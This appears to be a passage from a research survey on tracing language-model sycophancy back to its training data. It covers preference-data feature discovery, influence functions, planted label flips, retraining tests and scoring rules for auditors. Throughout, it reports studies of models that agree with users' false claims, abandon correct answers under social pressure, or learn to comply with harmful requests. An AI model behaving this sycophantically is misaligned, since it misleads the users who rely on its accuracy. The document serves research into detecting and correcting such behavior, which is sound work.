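Sharma et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. decided in advance to look for agreement. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli et al. (2025) developed a three-step method that finds features of preference data without researchers specifying them in advance.

1. An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair, the researchers subtract one list from the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
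2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if its verdicts correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices, controlling for the difference in length.

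For feature $j$, with value $z_j$ in a given pair and a difference in word count of $\ell$, the regression is

$$p(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(a + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell).$$

The first two steps, which do not use the labels, show how the responses in a dataset differ and therefore which preferences the dataset can measure. For instance, if both responses in every pair agree with the user, no rater can express a preference for correction. The third step shows which preferences the raters expressed.

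Movva and colleagues tested how well the features predicted labels in seven datasets. They measured accuracy as AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The researchers calculated that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on Chatbot Arena.

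On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, and the strongest examples were pairs in which voters had chosen unsafe content over a proper refusal. The researchers also reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained new reward models. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and accuracy on the other questions did not change significantly. This is close to a retraining test for a class answer, because a description led the researchers to the labels and changing those labels changed the result. For sycophancy, a developer would also need to reverse the same number of random labels as a control and train an assistant against each reward model.

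Movva and colleagues list 160 features across the seven datasets, and none of the descriptions mentions agreeing with the user. Among the closest, "expresses affirmation/well-wishing" in HH-RLHF had no effect on raters' choices, while an optimistic framing that omits critique in Community Alignment raised a response's chance of winning by 12 points. A feature in the Reddit data was giving direct answers that, among other things, don't challenge the premise, but it changed the chance of winning by only 1 point.

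This is weak evidence that raters are indifferent to agreement, because the method is poorly suited to detecting it. The embeddings cover the responses but not the prompts, and whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said. "Muscle turns into fat without exercise" is sycophantic if the user has just suggested it and an ordinary mistake if not. Movva and colleagues found that including the prompt did not improve their predictions, but a feature that matters in only a few percent of pairs could be important for sycophancy without changing average accuracy much. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, where agreement with an error is easiest to recognize.

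The results on HH-RLHF are consistent with this. The automatically discovered features recovered less than a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing, while Sharma and colleagues' 23 features, judged by a model that could read the whole conversation, predicted labels from part of the same dataset about as well as a reward model did. An auditor trying to discover a class related to sycophancy could start with only the pairs in which the user makes a claim, and train the autoencoder on embeddings that include the claim.

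### What raters chose and why they chose it

A class of labels can favor agreement even if no rater cared about agreement. Suppose raters always choose the warmer response, and the agreeing response is warmer in 1,200 of the 2,000 mixed pairs. The labels are then identical to those in the running example. In Chatbot Arena, votes for quality will also look like votes for agreement if the better of two models is the more agreeable one.

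Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by including 22 other features in their regression. They also hid features from the regression to gauge how much an unmeasured one might matter. But a regression cannot rule out a cause that nobody measured. Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten pairs that differ mainly in one feature. Across five features, including sycophancy, having more of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's. A reward model can thus favor features that people mildly dislike when they see them in isolation.

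The raters' choices could have caused the model's sycophancy even if agreement did not cause those choices. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not have influenced the raters, but add that a model can still learn them. In the warmth example, a reward model might learn to reward agreement if agreement is easier for it to detect than warmth.

A developer can test the second claim by relabeling the pairs and retraining, but testing the first requires showing raters pairs that differ only in agreement. The distinction also affects the repair, because relabeling should work whatever the raters' reasons were, while telling future raters not to reward agreement will achieve little if they were responding to warmth. Without an experiment on the raters, an answer key should record that the labels favored agreement and leave the reason unspecified.

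### Who judged, and under what instructions

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor responses that agree with a user's error. The agreeing response may feel more supportive, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and choose the response that seems correct. They conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter much, labels will favor agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses.

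Suppose raters who share the misconception choose agreement 80% of the time and other raters choose it 40% of the time. If the prompt writers do the rating, they choose agreement in 80% of mixed pairs. Independent raters, a quarter of whom share the misconception, choose it in 50%, so the preference disappears. But if raters favor agreement only because it feels supportive, changing the raters may make little difference.

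The existing datasets don't settle the matter. Prompt writers judged the responses in both Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, but the gap in favor of agreeable responses was much larger in Chatbot Arena. Prompt authorship can't be the whole explanation, though the datasets also differ in their topics and in how the responses were produced. Sharma and colleagues tested raters who had not written the prompts. For each misconception used to test the Claude 2 reward model, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that endorsed it and one that corrected it with an explanation. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They may have shared those misconceptions, or the endorsement may have persuaded them. Having prompt writers and independent raters judge the same pairs of responses would test the conjecture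 directly.

The evidence about instructions is better, at least for AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model write two grading rubrics for each, one emphasizing the value and one emphasizing its opposite. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubric. The rate was higher with the rubric emphasizing the value for all 20 values.

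The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased it and others reduced it. So the experiment shows that instructions can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do. If an AI judge supplied the labels, the class answer should quote the relevant part of the judge's instructions, because a developer would edit that part.

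Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's condition matters too. Someone who has spent hours reading distressing material may come to reward different responses. If $p_s$ is the probability that a rater in state $s$ prefers one response to another, the reward model learns from the average over the states in which raters worked:

$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[p_s(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

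If raters' states vary independently around their normal judgment, the effects average out as the dataset grows, but a persistent shift does not. Suppose rested raters choose agreement in 50% of mixed pairs and exhausted raters in 70%. If exhausted raters supply half the labels, raters choose agreement in 60% of the pairs overall, however many more labels the developer collects under the same conditions.

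Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and do not claim that it explains any particular model. They focus mainly on emotionally intense validation, which a response can offer without endorsing a false claim. The hypothesis would also be hard to check in existing data, because preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify raters, but usually omit workload, breaks and what the rater had read beforehand. If an auditor names exhausted raters as the cause, there may currently be no way to score that answer.

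The answer should mention the rater only if the type of rater affects the labels. If every group of raters chooses agreement in about 60% of mixed pairs, adding "tired crowdworkers" makes the answer too specific, like saying that Sophie the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet. If only raters told to be supportive do this, the answer should include that instruction, because the developer could change it.

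For some models, an answer that names a class of judgments in which raters favored agreement would be entirely wrong. In half of OLMo 3's preference data, Qwen3-32B's response is always marked as preferred, and nobody judged the pairs. No response in that half openly gives in to pushback, so the description "labels that favored agreement" would select few or none of its pairs. Blank and colleagues' retraining experiments instead support the description "labels that favored the more sycophantic model's response."

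## Naming individual training examples

A class description identifies the kind of label a developer should look for. An auditor can also name the examples themselves, for instance by listing numbered preference pairs. The list must be limited, because a ranking of all 20,000 pairs in the running example would include the cause however poorly the auditor ranked them. A usable answer gives a ranked list with a stated cutoff, specifies the behavior the list is meant to explain, and predicts what will happen if the developer removes or relabels the listed pairs. The same requirements apply to lists of SFT examples.

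### Influence functions

The most direct way to learn what one example did is to retrain the model without it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation. Testing every example this way would take 20,000 training runs for the example model. Influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics, use a single trained model to estimate the result of retraining.

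Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples. Give example $i$, whose own loss is $\ell_i$, a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best parameters are now those that minimize $L + \varepsilon \ell_i$, and since the slope is zero at a minimum,

$$\nabla L(\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell_i(\theta) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i = 0$, where the matrix $H$ (the Hessian) describes how sharply the average loss curves. Solving this equation shows how the parameters move. If $f$ is the aspect of the model that the auditor cares about, the chain rule then gives the influence of example $i$ on it:

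$$\mathcal{I}_f(i) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i.$$

Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so $f$ changes by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(i)/n$.

The simplified reward model from the running example has one parameter, the score gap in favor of agreement, which training sets at 0.405. For a label that favors agreement, the slope of the loss is −0.4, and the curvature of the average loss is 0.024. The formula predicts that removing one such label will lower the gap by 0.4/(0.024 × 20,000), or 0.00083. The exact answer, $\ln(1200/800) - \ln(1199/800)$, is the same to five decimal places.

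An auditor can estimate the effect of removing a group of labels by adding up the individual estimates, but the sum becomes less accurate as the group grows. For 100 agreeing labels, the sum predicts that the gap will fall by 0.083, and the true fall is 0.087. For 600, it predicts a fall of 0.50, and the true fall is 0.69. If the developer removed all 1,200, every remaining mixed pair would favor correction and the gap would fall without limit, but the sum predicts a fall of 1.0.

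Language models have too many parameters for anyone to invert $H$ exactly, and training rarely stops at an exact minimum. Min and colleagues approximate the inverse and compress each example's gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. They acknowledge that the error may grow with model size, and that computing the exact values to check this is infeasible for a large model.

### The target set and the flipped labels

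The auditor must choose $f$ before using the formula. Usually $f$ is the model's loss on a small target set, so the auditor must decide in advance which behavior counts as better. Min and colleagues used 171 preference pairs in which the less sycophantic response was preferred. A training label gets a high score if giving it more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting those preferences.

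They used this target set to search for the roughly 625 labels they had flipped toward sycophancy among 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. To choose those labels, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how sycophantic each response was, and flipped only labels where the two responses were fairly close. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and ranked the labels by influence.

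Influence functions scored an AUC of 0.711, where guessing would score 0.5. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen flipped label above a randomly chosen unflipped one. Four other methods, which look for pairs unlike the target set or pairs on which the reward model is unsure, scored between 0.53 and 0.59. Influence functions also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, by 14.8% and 11.9%, with false-alarm rates matched in each comparison. The judges were at some disadvantage, because their instructions were to choose the more helpful and honest response, and only the three worked examples hinted at sycophancy.

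In a parallel experiment on raters' bias toward long responses, the results depended heavily on the target set. The AUC was 0.800 with a target set of concise preferred responses. With long preferred responses it was 0.202, so the method put most of the flipped labels near the bottom of the list. With concise responses from a different dataset it was 0.620. The size of the target set mattered less, since about 50 pairs were enough.

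The wording of a hypothesis can matter as much as its subject. Blank and colleagues scored preference pairs with a method that uses a written instruction describing the behavior. When they told OLMo 3's SFT model that it yields to social pressure and changes disputed answers, it abandoned correct answers 38.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The rate barely moved when they told it that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with the user, so an auditor who picked that instruction would have been searching for the wrong thing.

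*Concept Influence* (2026) replaces individual test examples with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. This may make the target less dependent on the quirks of a few examples, but someone still has to choose the concept. If the "less sycophantic" responses in the pairs that define it are also colder or shorter, any of these methods may return labels that favored warmth or length.

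### What planted flips can establish

The experiment shows that influence functions can find labels that conflict with a chosen standard, but a natural cause of sycophancy may not involve such labels. The planted labels are a small minority that contradict the original raters. In the running example, however, raters chose the agreeing response in most of the mixed pairs, so the labels responsible match what raters usually chose.

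Min and colleagues also examined the unaltered data. Four annotators, who could not see the original labels, picked the more helpful response in each of the 100 pairs ranked highest using the sycophancy target set. They disagreed with the original label in 55 of these pairs, compared with 33 of 100 random pairs. Sampling chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the annotators were judging helpfulness, so the result does not show that the 55 labels favored sycophancy or caused it. The figure of 47 mislabeled pairs in 100 comes from the experiment on length, where the random sample had 13.

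A retraining test could show that, and Min and colleagues ran something close to one on the planted data. They flipped the 939 highest-ranked labels and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the 171 target pairs rose from 56% to 72%, above the 63% reached by a reward model trained on the unaltered data. However, they had used the same 171 pairs to choose which labels to flip, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Accuracy on 150 pairs in which raters had preferred the more sycophantic response fell from 74% to 68%. A stronger test would measure sycophancy on fresh prompts and compare the result with that of flipping 939 random labels.

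### Rare causes and false discoveries

If a key lists the responsible examples, an auditor's list can be scored by precision and recall, as class descriptions can. Precision among the top $k$ examples is useful when a developer has time to review only $k$ of them. Precision and recall both depend on where the list ends. If the key for the running example is the 1,200 labels that favor agreeing with an error, and an auditor ranks all 20,000 pairs, the full list has 100% recall but 6% precision.

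| Pairs listed | In the key | Precision | Recall | Expected in a random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 5% | 6 |
| 1,200 | 420 | 35% | 35% | 72 |
| 6,000 | 900 | 15% | 75% | 360 |
| 20,000 | 1,200 | 6% | 100% | 1,200 |

The last column reflects the low base rate. When few examples are responsible, even a detector with a respectable AUC produces mostly false alarms. To catch 80% of the planted flips, Min and colleagues' method must also flag 51% of the other labels. The resulting list of 7,850 labels contains about 500 flipped ones, a precision of 6.4%, compared with 4.2% for a random list. Averaged over all cutoffs that find further flips, the method's precision was 12.1%, nearly three times the base rate. That is good enough to decide which pairs to review first, but a developer who relabeled everything on a long list would mostly change labels that nobody had flipped.

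A list of statistically significant pairs can still be mostly wrong. If an auditor tests each of the 20,000 pairs with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 940 of the 18,800 pairs outside the key will pass. If the test also catches half of the 1,200 pairs in the key, 61% of the resulting list is wrong. The expected share of wrong entries is called the false discovery rate, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level. The procedure sorts the pairs by p-value and sets a cutoff that depends on the length of the list. To keep the rate below 10%, every pair on a list of 400 out of 20,000 would need a p-value of 0.002 or less.

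*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) applies this procedure to lists of documents suspected of being in a model's training data. It computes p-values by comparing each document with documents known to be absent from that data. An auditor of sycophancy usually has the training data already and instead needs p-values for the claim that an example affected the behavior.

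*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes a way to control false discoveries, meaning examples wrongly identified as having an effect. It trains models on many random subsets of the data and estimates each example's average effect from the subsets that contained it. It also adds dummy entries, called knockoffs, which are recorded as belonging to subsets but never used in training. Any apparent effect of a dummy is noise, so the number of dummies that score above a cutoff indicates how many real examples did so by chance.

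### Predicting what removal will do

Precision and recall need a key that lists the responsible examples, and for natural sycophancy no such list exists. An alternative is to score the auditor's predictions. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe how researchers compute it:

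1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of the examples.
2. Retrain the model on each subset several times and average the outcome, such as its sycophancy rate.
3. Predict the outcome for each subset from the attribution method, typically by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the averages.

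A score of 1 means that the method put the subsets in the right order. The difficulty is that retraining on exactly the same data gives different results, because the order of the examples and some initial parameters are random. Let $\lambda$ be the variance due to this randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If the researchers train $R$ models on each subset, Vary and colleagues show that an ordinary correlation shrinks to

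$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

Vary and colleagues found a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. A method whose true correlation is 0.6 would score about 0.29 on the image classifier with one run per subset and 0.46 with five, compared with 0.51 and 0.58 on GPT-2. Comparing scores from different models without a correction is therefore unfair. They estimate the noise from repeated runs and remove its effect, which let them reproduce the usual five-run score with between a half and a fifth of the retraining.

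The score may work poorly when the cause is spread across many examples. A random half of the running example's data will nearly always contain between 565 and 635 of the 1,200 agreeing labels. Because the subsets differ so little in how many of these labels they contain, $\lambda$ could be large. Researchers could choose subsets that differ more in the suspected pairs, but they would then be testing the auditor's hypothesis rather than the whole ranking.

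Randomness affects the attribution scores too. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognize digits and swapped the order of two images. One image's influence score was high when the network saw it early and much lower when the network saw it later. They propose calling a set of examples influential only if a statistical test can distinguish models trained with it from models trained without it. In the simplest case, the influence $\mu$ is the shift in the outcome divided by the standard deviation across runs.

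Suppose the example model's sycophancy rate varies with a standard deviation of 1 point when the model is retrained with new random settings. Dropping the 100 most influential pairs lowered the rate by 1 point, so $\mu$ is 1. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the fall from one retrained model only 26% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 13 runs with the pairs and 13 without. The 16-point fall from relabeling 1,200 pairs would be obvious in a single run.

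Few published comparisons repeat the training that often. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its training runs varied by about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. An effect can also be clear across a group of runs but uncertain in individual runs. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with grading rubrics, 19 of the 20 models trained to emphasize a value scored above the baseline for sycophancy, and all 20 trained on the opposites scored below it. However, the confidence intervals of 38 of the 40 models overlapped the baseline's.

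A retraining test checks only whether removing the listed examples reduces the behavior more than removing the same number at random, which is narrower than what the datamodeling score measures. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports such a test on OLMo 2 7B, which became more likely during DPO to fulfill harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. The researchers averaged the change in activations between the SFT model's refusals and the DPO model's compliant responses. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activations between each pair's two responses matched that average change. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behavior by 63%, more than removing pairs chosen at random, by a language-model judge, or by a gradient-based method. Swapping the labels on the top 30,000 pairs instead of removing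 them cut it by 78%.

### When many examples teach the same lesson

The highest-ranked pairs in Goodfire's test were easy to understand because in each, the preferred response fulfilled a harmful or explicit request and the other refused. Critics of naming individual examples can object that sycophancy may have no such pairs. If thousands of examples each contribute a little, a list of the "most influential" is nearly arbitrary. In the simplified reward model, all 1,200 agreeing labels have the same influence and the same degree of responsibility, so ranking them is meaningless.

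Blank and colleagues found evidence that OLMo 3 is like this. They used Goodfire's method to remove up to 60,000 of the model's 260,000 preference pairs and saw no real reduction in sycophancy. They then tried to concentrate the behavior by training a model on the 25,000 pairs that best matched their description of yielding to pressure. With OLMo 3's own training settings, this model was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. The same selection method did work on an older preference dataset, which suggests that the failure on OLMo 3's data wasn't simply due to a faulty method.

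Reading the pairs would not have helped either, since only 11 contained a factual correction by the user. When exactly one of two responses endorsed a user's false premise, the label favored that response 10.6% of the time. An auditor who listed the pairs where the label favored the endorsement would have a short list, outnumbered by pairs whose labels favored the other response.

Blank and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of the pairs in which a large model's response is always preferred to a small model's. The sycophancy rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, the last of which is close to the official DPO model's rate. At 50,000 pairs, the rise over the SFT model is about one percentage point for every 3,400 pairs. These results show how redundant the data is, but not whether the signal is spread evenly, because a random subset would also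 contain its share of any concentrated group. Redundancy also makes removal a weak test, because if 75,000 pairs are enough, a developer could delete tens of thousands that had contributed and see no change. The failed attempt to concentrate the behavior is therefore better evidence than the failed attempt to filter it out.

The Alignment Forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove behaviors that OLMo picks up in SFT, including telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", but deleting the 10% of documents that each attribution method ranked highest did not make the model say this less often. For most behaviors, no method beat random deletion. The methods did work when the researchers mixed harmful examples into harmless data, so success on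 planted examples is a poor guide to success on behaviors that a model learns from ordinary training data.

A natural alternative to scoring individual examples is to score groups, partly because adding up individual scores ignores how examples can substitute for one another. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model's prediction becomes without it. For single examples, the results agree with influence functions. Among sets, more varied ones tend to score higher, because a second example that teaches the same thing adds little information. An auditor would still need to find out whether the set pushed the model toward or away from sycophancy, since removing it could increase uncertainty in either case.

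A harder problem is deciding which groups to score. There are too many possible sets of 1,200 pairs to test them all, so the auditor has to form groups by some principle, such as a shared topic or source. Goodfire's researchers grouped pairs by the model that wrote the responses, and removing the pairs from four of the 20 models cut the harmful behavior by 84%. For OLMo 3's sycophancy, too, which models wrote the two responses predicts the outcome better than any list of pairs does. But once the auditor describes a group by its source, the answer names a dataset or a class of labels. For a model like OLMo 3, "no short list accounts for this" should count as a correct answer at the level of examples, if the auditor has tested it.

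Short lists of training examples do exist for other behaviors. In *Concept Influence*, models fine-tuned on a full set of insecure code had "evil" scores of about 1%, while those fine-tuned on a subset chosen by influence had scores of about 10%. But a list may apply to only one model and explain little. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence functions to raise and lower misalignment caused by fine-tuning on bad advice. The most influential examples differed from model to model, and the researchers could not say what made them influential. Influence rose somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting by influence. Yang and colleagues' projection scores also rate individual examples, but nobody has retrained a model to test those ratings.

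### From the reward model to the assistant

Min and colleagues' scores estimate a label's influence on a reward model, which can be very different from its influence on the assistant that users talk to. In the simplified calculation, a small change in the reward gap changes the assistant's sycophancy rate by that amount times $s(1-s)/\beta$, where $s$ is the current rate. On prompts where the SFT model endorses the user's error 30% of the time, $s$ is 50% after optimization. On prompts where it does so 2% of the time, $s$ is only about 4.5%, so the same change in the reward gap has a sixth of the effect. A label that mainly affects the second kind of prompt could therefore rank at the top for influence on the reward model and near the bottom for influence on the assistant.

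Optimization also pushes the assistant toward the highest-scoring responses it can write, which may be unlike anything in the target set. Thorough corrections that are rare at first could come to dominate, in the kind of reversal that Shapira and colleagues proved possible. In that case, the labels that trained the reward model to score thoroughness highly might do more to limit sycophancy than any label on a mixed pair.

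*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the influence function for the DPO loss, so for models trained with DPO, the scores apply to the assistant's own parameters. The target is still a set of preference pairs, which the paper warns is not a perfect guide to how the model will generalize. An auditor of sycophancy could instead let $f$ be the probability that the assistant abandons a correct answer.

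*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) applies attribution to the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. In a test on reducing toxic language, its method discarded about half of the training records in each round and got better results in less time. But those records are the assistant's own responses and their rewards, and the paper treats the choice of preference data for the reward model as a separate problem. To trace an assistant's sycophancy to raters' labels, an auditor would have to estimate the labels' influence through both reward model training and reinforcement learning, or change the labels and retrain both the reward model and the assistant. Min and colleagues retrained only the reward model, so the effect of their flagged labels on an assistant remains unmeasured.

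## Partial credit for incomplete and partly wrong answers

An auditor's report will rarely match the answer key exactly, so anyone who gives partial credit has to decide how much to deduct for each kind of mistake.

### Five kinds of imperfect answer

| Kind | Answer in the running example | What a scoring rule should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right but coarse | "Preference training" | Give some credit, but only for what the answer adds to the no-access baseline |
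| Right stage, wrong class | "Raters preferred longer responses" | Give less credit than for the stage alone |
| One cause of several | "The SFT examples", when preference training also contributed | Give credit in proportion to the effect |
| Right link in the chain, not its origin | "The reward model scores agreement above correction", when the key also asks about labels | Give full credit for that link, none for the origin, and no penalty |
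| Long list containing the truth | All 20,000 preference pairs | Give less credit as the list grows |

An answer that names the wrong class should lose points because a developer might act on it, relabeling pairs that had nothing to do with the problem and paying for a training run. Such answers often sound reasonable. *RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a software bug in which tables exported as HTML ignored the user's number formats. An existing tool identified two functions that handle HTML options and table columns as the cause. Both were related to the symptom, but the fault was in the function that writes the HTML. "Raters preferred warmth" could be the same kind of mistake in an audit of sycophancy.

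Researchers who build tools to locate software bugs have used two opposite rules to score answers when there are several causes. *LocAgent* (2025) counts a success only if the tool finds every file that needs to change, while *Inquest* (2026) accepts one correct file. Neither rule suits causes whose effects differ in size. Of the 30 points of sycophancy that the example model gained after pre-training, SFT added 10 and the agreeing labels account for 16. An auditor given credit in proportion to effect would get 33% for naming only SFT, 53% for naming only the labels, and 87% for naming both.

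Proportional credit is harder to assign when causes interact. In the invented version of the GPT-4o update, the sycophancy rate rose from 5.5% with neither change to the reward to 39.0% with both. Removing only the thumbs signal undoes 82% of that rise, and restoring only the primary signal undoes 50%, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging each change's effect over the orders in which the developer could have made them. It assigns 66% to the thumbs signal and 34% to the weakened primary signal.

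A long list of answers can be useless even when it contains the correct one. *The Recall Trap* (2026) concerns tools that select code for a model to repair, with a fixed limit on how much they can include. The setting that found the largest number of relevant files led to fewer repairs, because the selected passages often came from the right file but left out the lines that mattered.

### Credit for part of the path

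One way to score a coarse answer is to measure how much of the path to the full answer it covers in a taxonomy. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* to score models that identify objects in pictures. "Conifer" is a true but incomplete answer for a Norway spruce, so it should score better than the name of the wrong tree.

Hierarchical precision ($hP$) is the share of the steps on the auditor's path that are also on the key's path. Hierarchical recall ($hR$) is the share of the key's steps that the auditor's path includes. The score ($hF$) combines the two the same way as the F1 for class descriptions.

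Suppose the key explains only sycophancy toward users who ask about their own work. The path has three steps: preference training, judgments that favor agreement, and such judgments about the user's work.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Raters prefer agreement | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Raters prefer agreement about the user's own work | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
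| Raters prefer length | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 |

The scores rank the answers sensibly. "Raters prefer length" gets credit for implying the right stage but scores below an answer that names only the stage. If the answer key explains sycophancy in general, its path ends at judgments that favor agreement, so the own-work answer is too specific and its score falls to 0.80.

These scores exclude the root of the tree, the category that contains everything, as *An Analysis of Hierarchical Text Classification Using Word Embeddings* (2018) recommends. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues include it. With the root included, an auditor who blamed SFT would score 0.33 for agreeing with the answer key that the cause was somewhere in training.

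A scorer can also change the price of vagueness. *Hierarchical confusion matrix for classification performance evaluation* (2023) gives the general form

$$hF_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,hP\,hR}{\beta^2\,hP + hR},$$

in which a smaller $\beta$ puts more weight on precision. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in RLHF.) At $\beta = 0.5$, "preference training" scores 0.71 and "raters prefer length" 0.45. At $\beta = 2$ they score 0.38 and 0.36, so an auditor who knows only the stage has little to lose by guessing a class. The number of steps also matters. If the key's author adds a step for mixed pairs between the stage and the agreement class, "preference training" drops from 0.50 to 0.40, although nothing about the model or the answer has changed.

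The method has a more basic problem with reward features. Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013) explain in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* that the categories must be related as subclass to class, so that anything in a category also belongs to every category above it. Judgments about the user's own work fit because they are a kind of preference judgment, but a rater's judgment is not a kind of reward feature. If the key placed the reward feature between the stage and the judgments, an auditor who named the judgments would automatically get credit for the feature. That credit could be undeserved, because a reward model trained on labels that favor agreement might have learned to reward warmth instead. The reward feature therefore needs its own entry in the key and its own score.

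### Narrowing the search

Another rule gives credit for how much of the training data an answer excludes. The idea is old in software research. *Fault Localization Using Textual Similarities* (2012) scores a tool by the percentage of a program that a programmer no longer has to search. In the running example, naming preference training excludes the 100,000 SFT examples, or 83% of the 120,000 training examples. Naming the 1,200 agreeing pairs excludes 99%. These percentages look close, but the first answer leaves 20,000 examples to read and the second leaves 1,200.

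Bits show the difference better, because each bit halves the number of candidates. If an answer narrows $N$ examples to $n$, it earns

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n}.$$

Naming the stage earns $\log_2(120{,}000/20{,}000)$, or 2.6 bits, and naming the 1,200 pairs earns 6.6 bits. A list of all 20,000 pairs also earns 2.6 bits, as it should, because it conveys no more than the stage's name. The overly broad description "raters chose the response that agreed more with the user", which selected 6,200 pairs including all 1,200 in the key, earns 4.3 bits.

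The formula depends only on the length of the answer, so a scorer must also define when an answer is right. If one responsible example is enough, a correct single pair scores 16.9 bits. An auditor who has found the 2,000 mixed pairs and picks one at random has a 60% chance of being right, for an expected score of 10.1 bits. That is more than the score for correctly naming all 1,200 responsible pairs. Requiring the answer to include the whole key prevents this but still rewards confident guessing. Suppose an auditor is certain of the stage but unsure of the class. If a wrong answer scores nothing, naming the class has a higher expected score than naming only the stage whenever the chance of being right about the class exceeds 2.6/6.6, or 39%.

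In a better version, the auditor divides a probability of 1 among the examples. If $q_i$ is the share given to example $i$, the score is the average of $\log_2(N q_i)$ over the examples in the key. An auditor who puts all the probability on the wrong class scores minus infinity. An auditor who is 40% sure of the class could give it 40% of the probability and spread the rest evenly over all 20,000 pairs. This scores 5.4 bits if the class is right and 1.8 if a different class of 1,200 pairs is responsible, or 3.3 on average. That is more than the auditor would score by naming only the stage, and they have no reason to overstate their confidence.

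Counting examples also favors answers that name small datasets. If SFT were the cause, naming it would earn only 0.26 bits, because most of the training examples are SFT examples. A scorer can correct for this by starting from the no-access auditor's beliefs instead. If that auditor gives preference training an 80% chance and SFT 10%, correctly naming preference training earns 0.32 bits and correctly naming SFT earns 3.3. But no such correction makes bits comparable across different kinds of answer. Picking one reward feature from a list of 23 earns 4.5 bits, but adding them to bits earned by excluding training examples would be meaningless, because they come from excluding features.

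### Retraining credit

The third rule gives credit based on what happens when a developer acts on the answer, regardless of how the answer is worded. The credit is the percentage of the 20-point rise during preference training that the developer's change removes. Based on the earlier retraining results, an answer that names the stage gets 100, the reward feature 85, the agreeing labels 80, and the labels about the user's own work 60.

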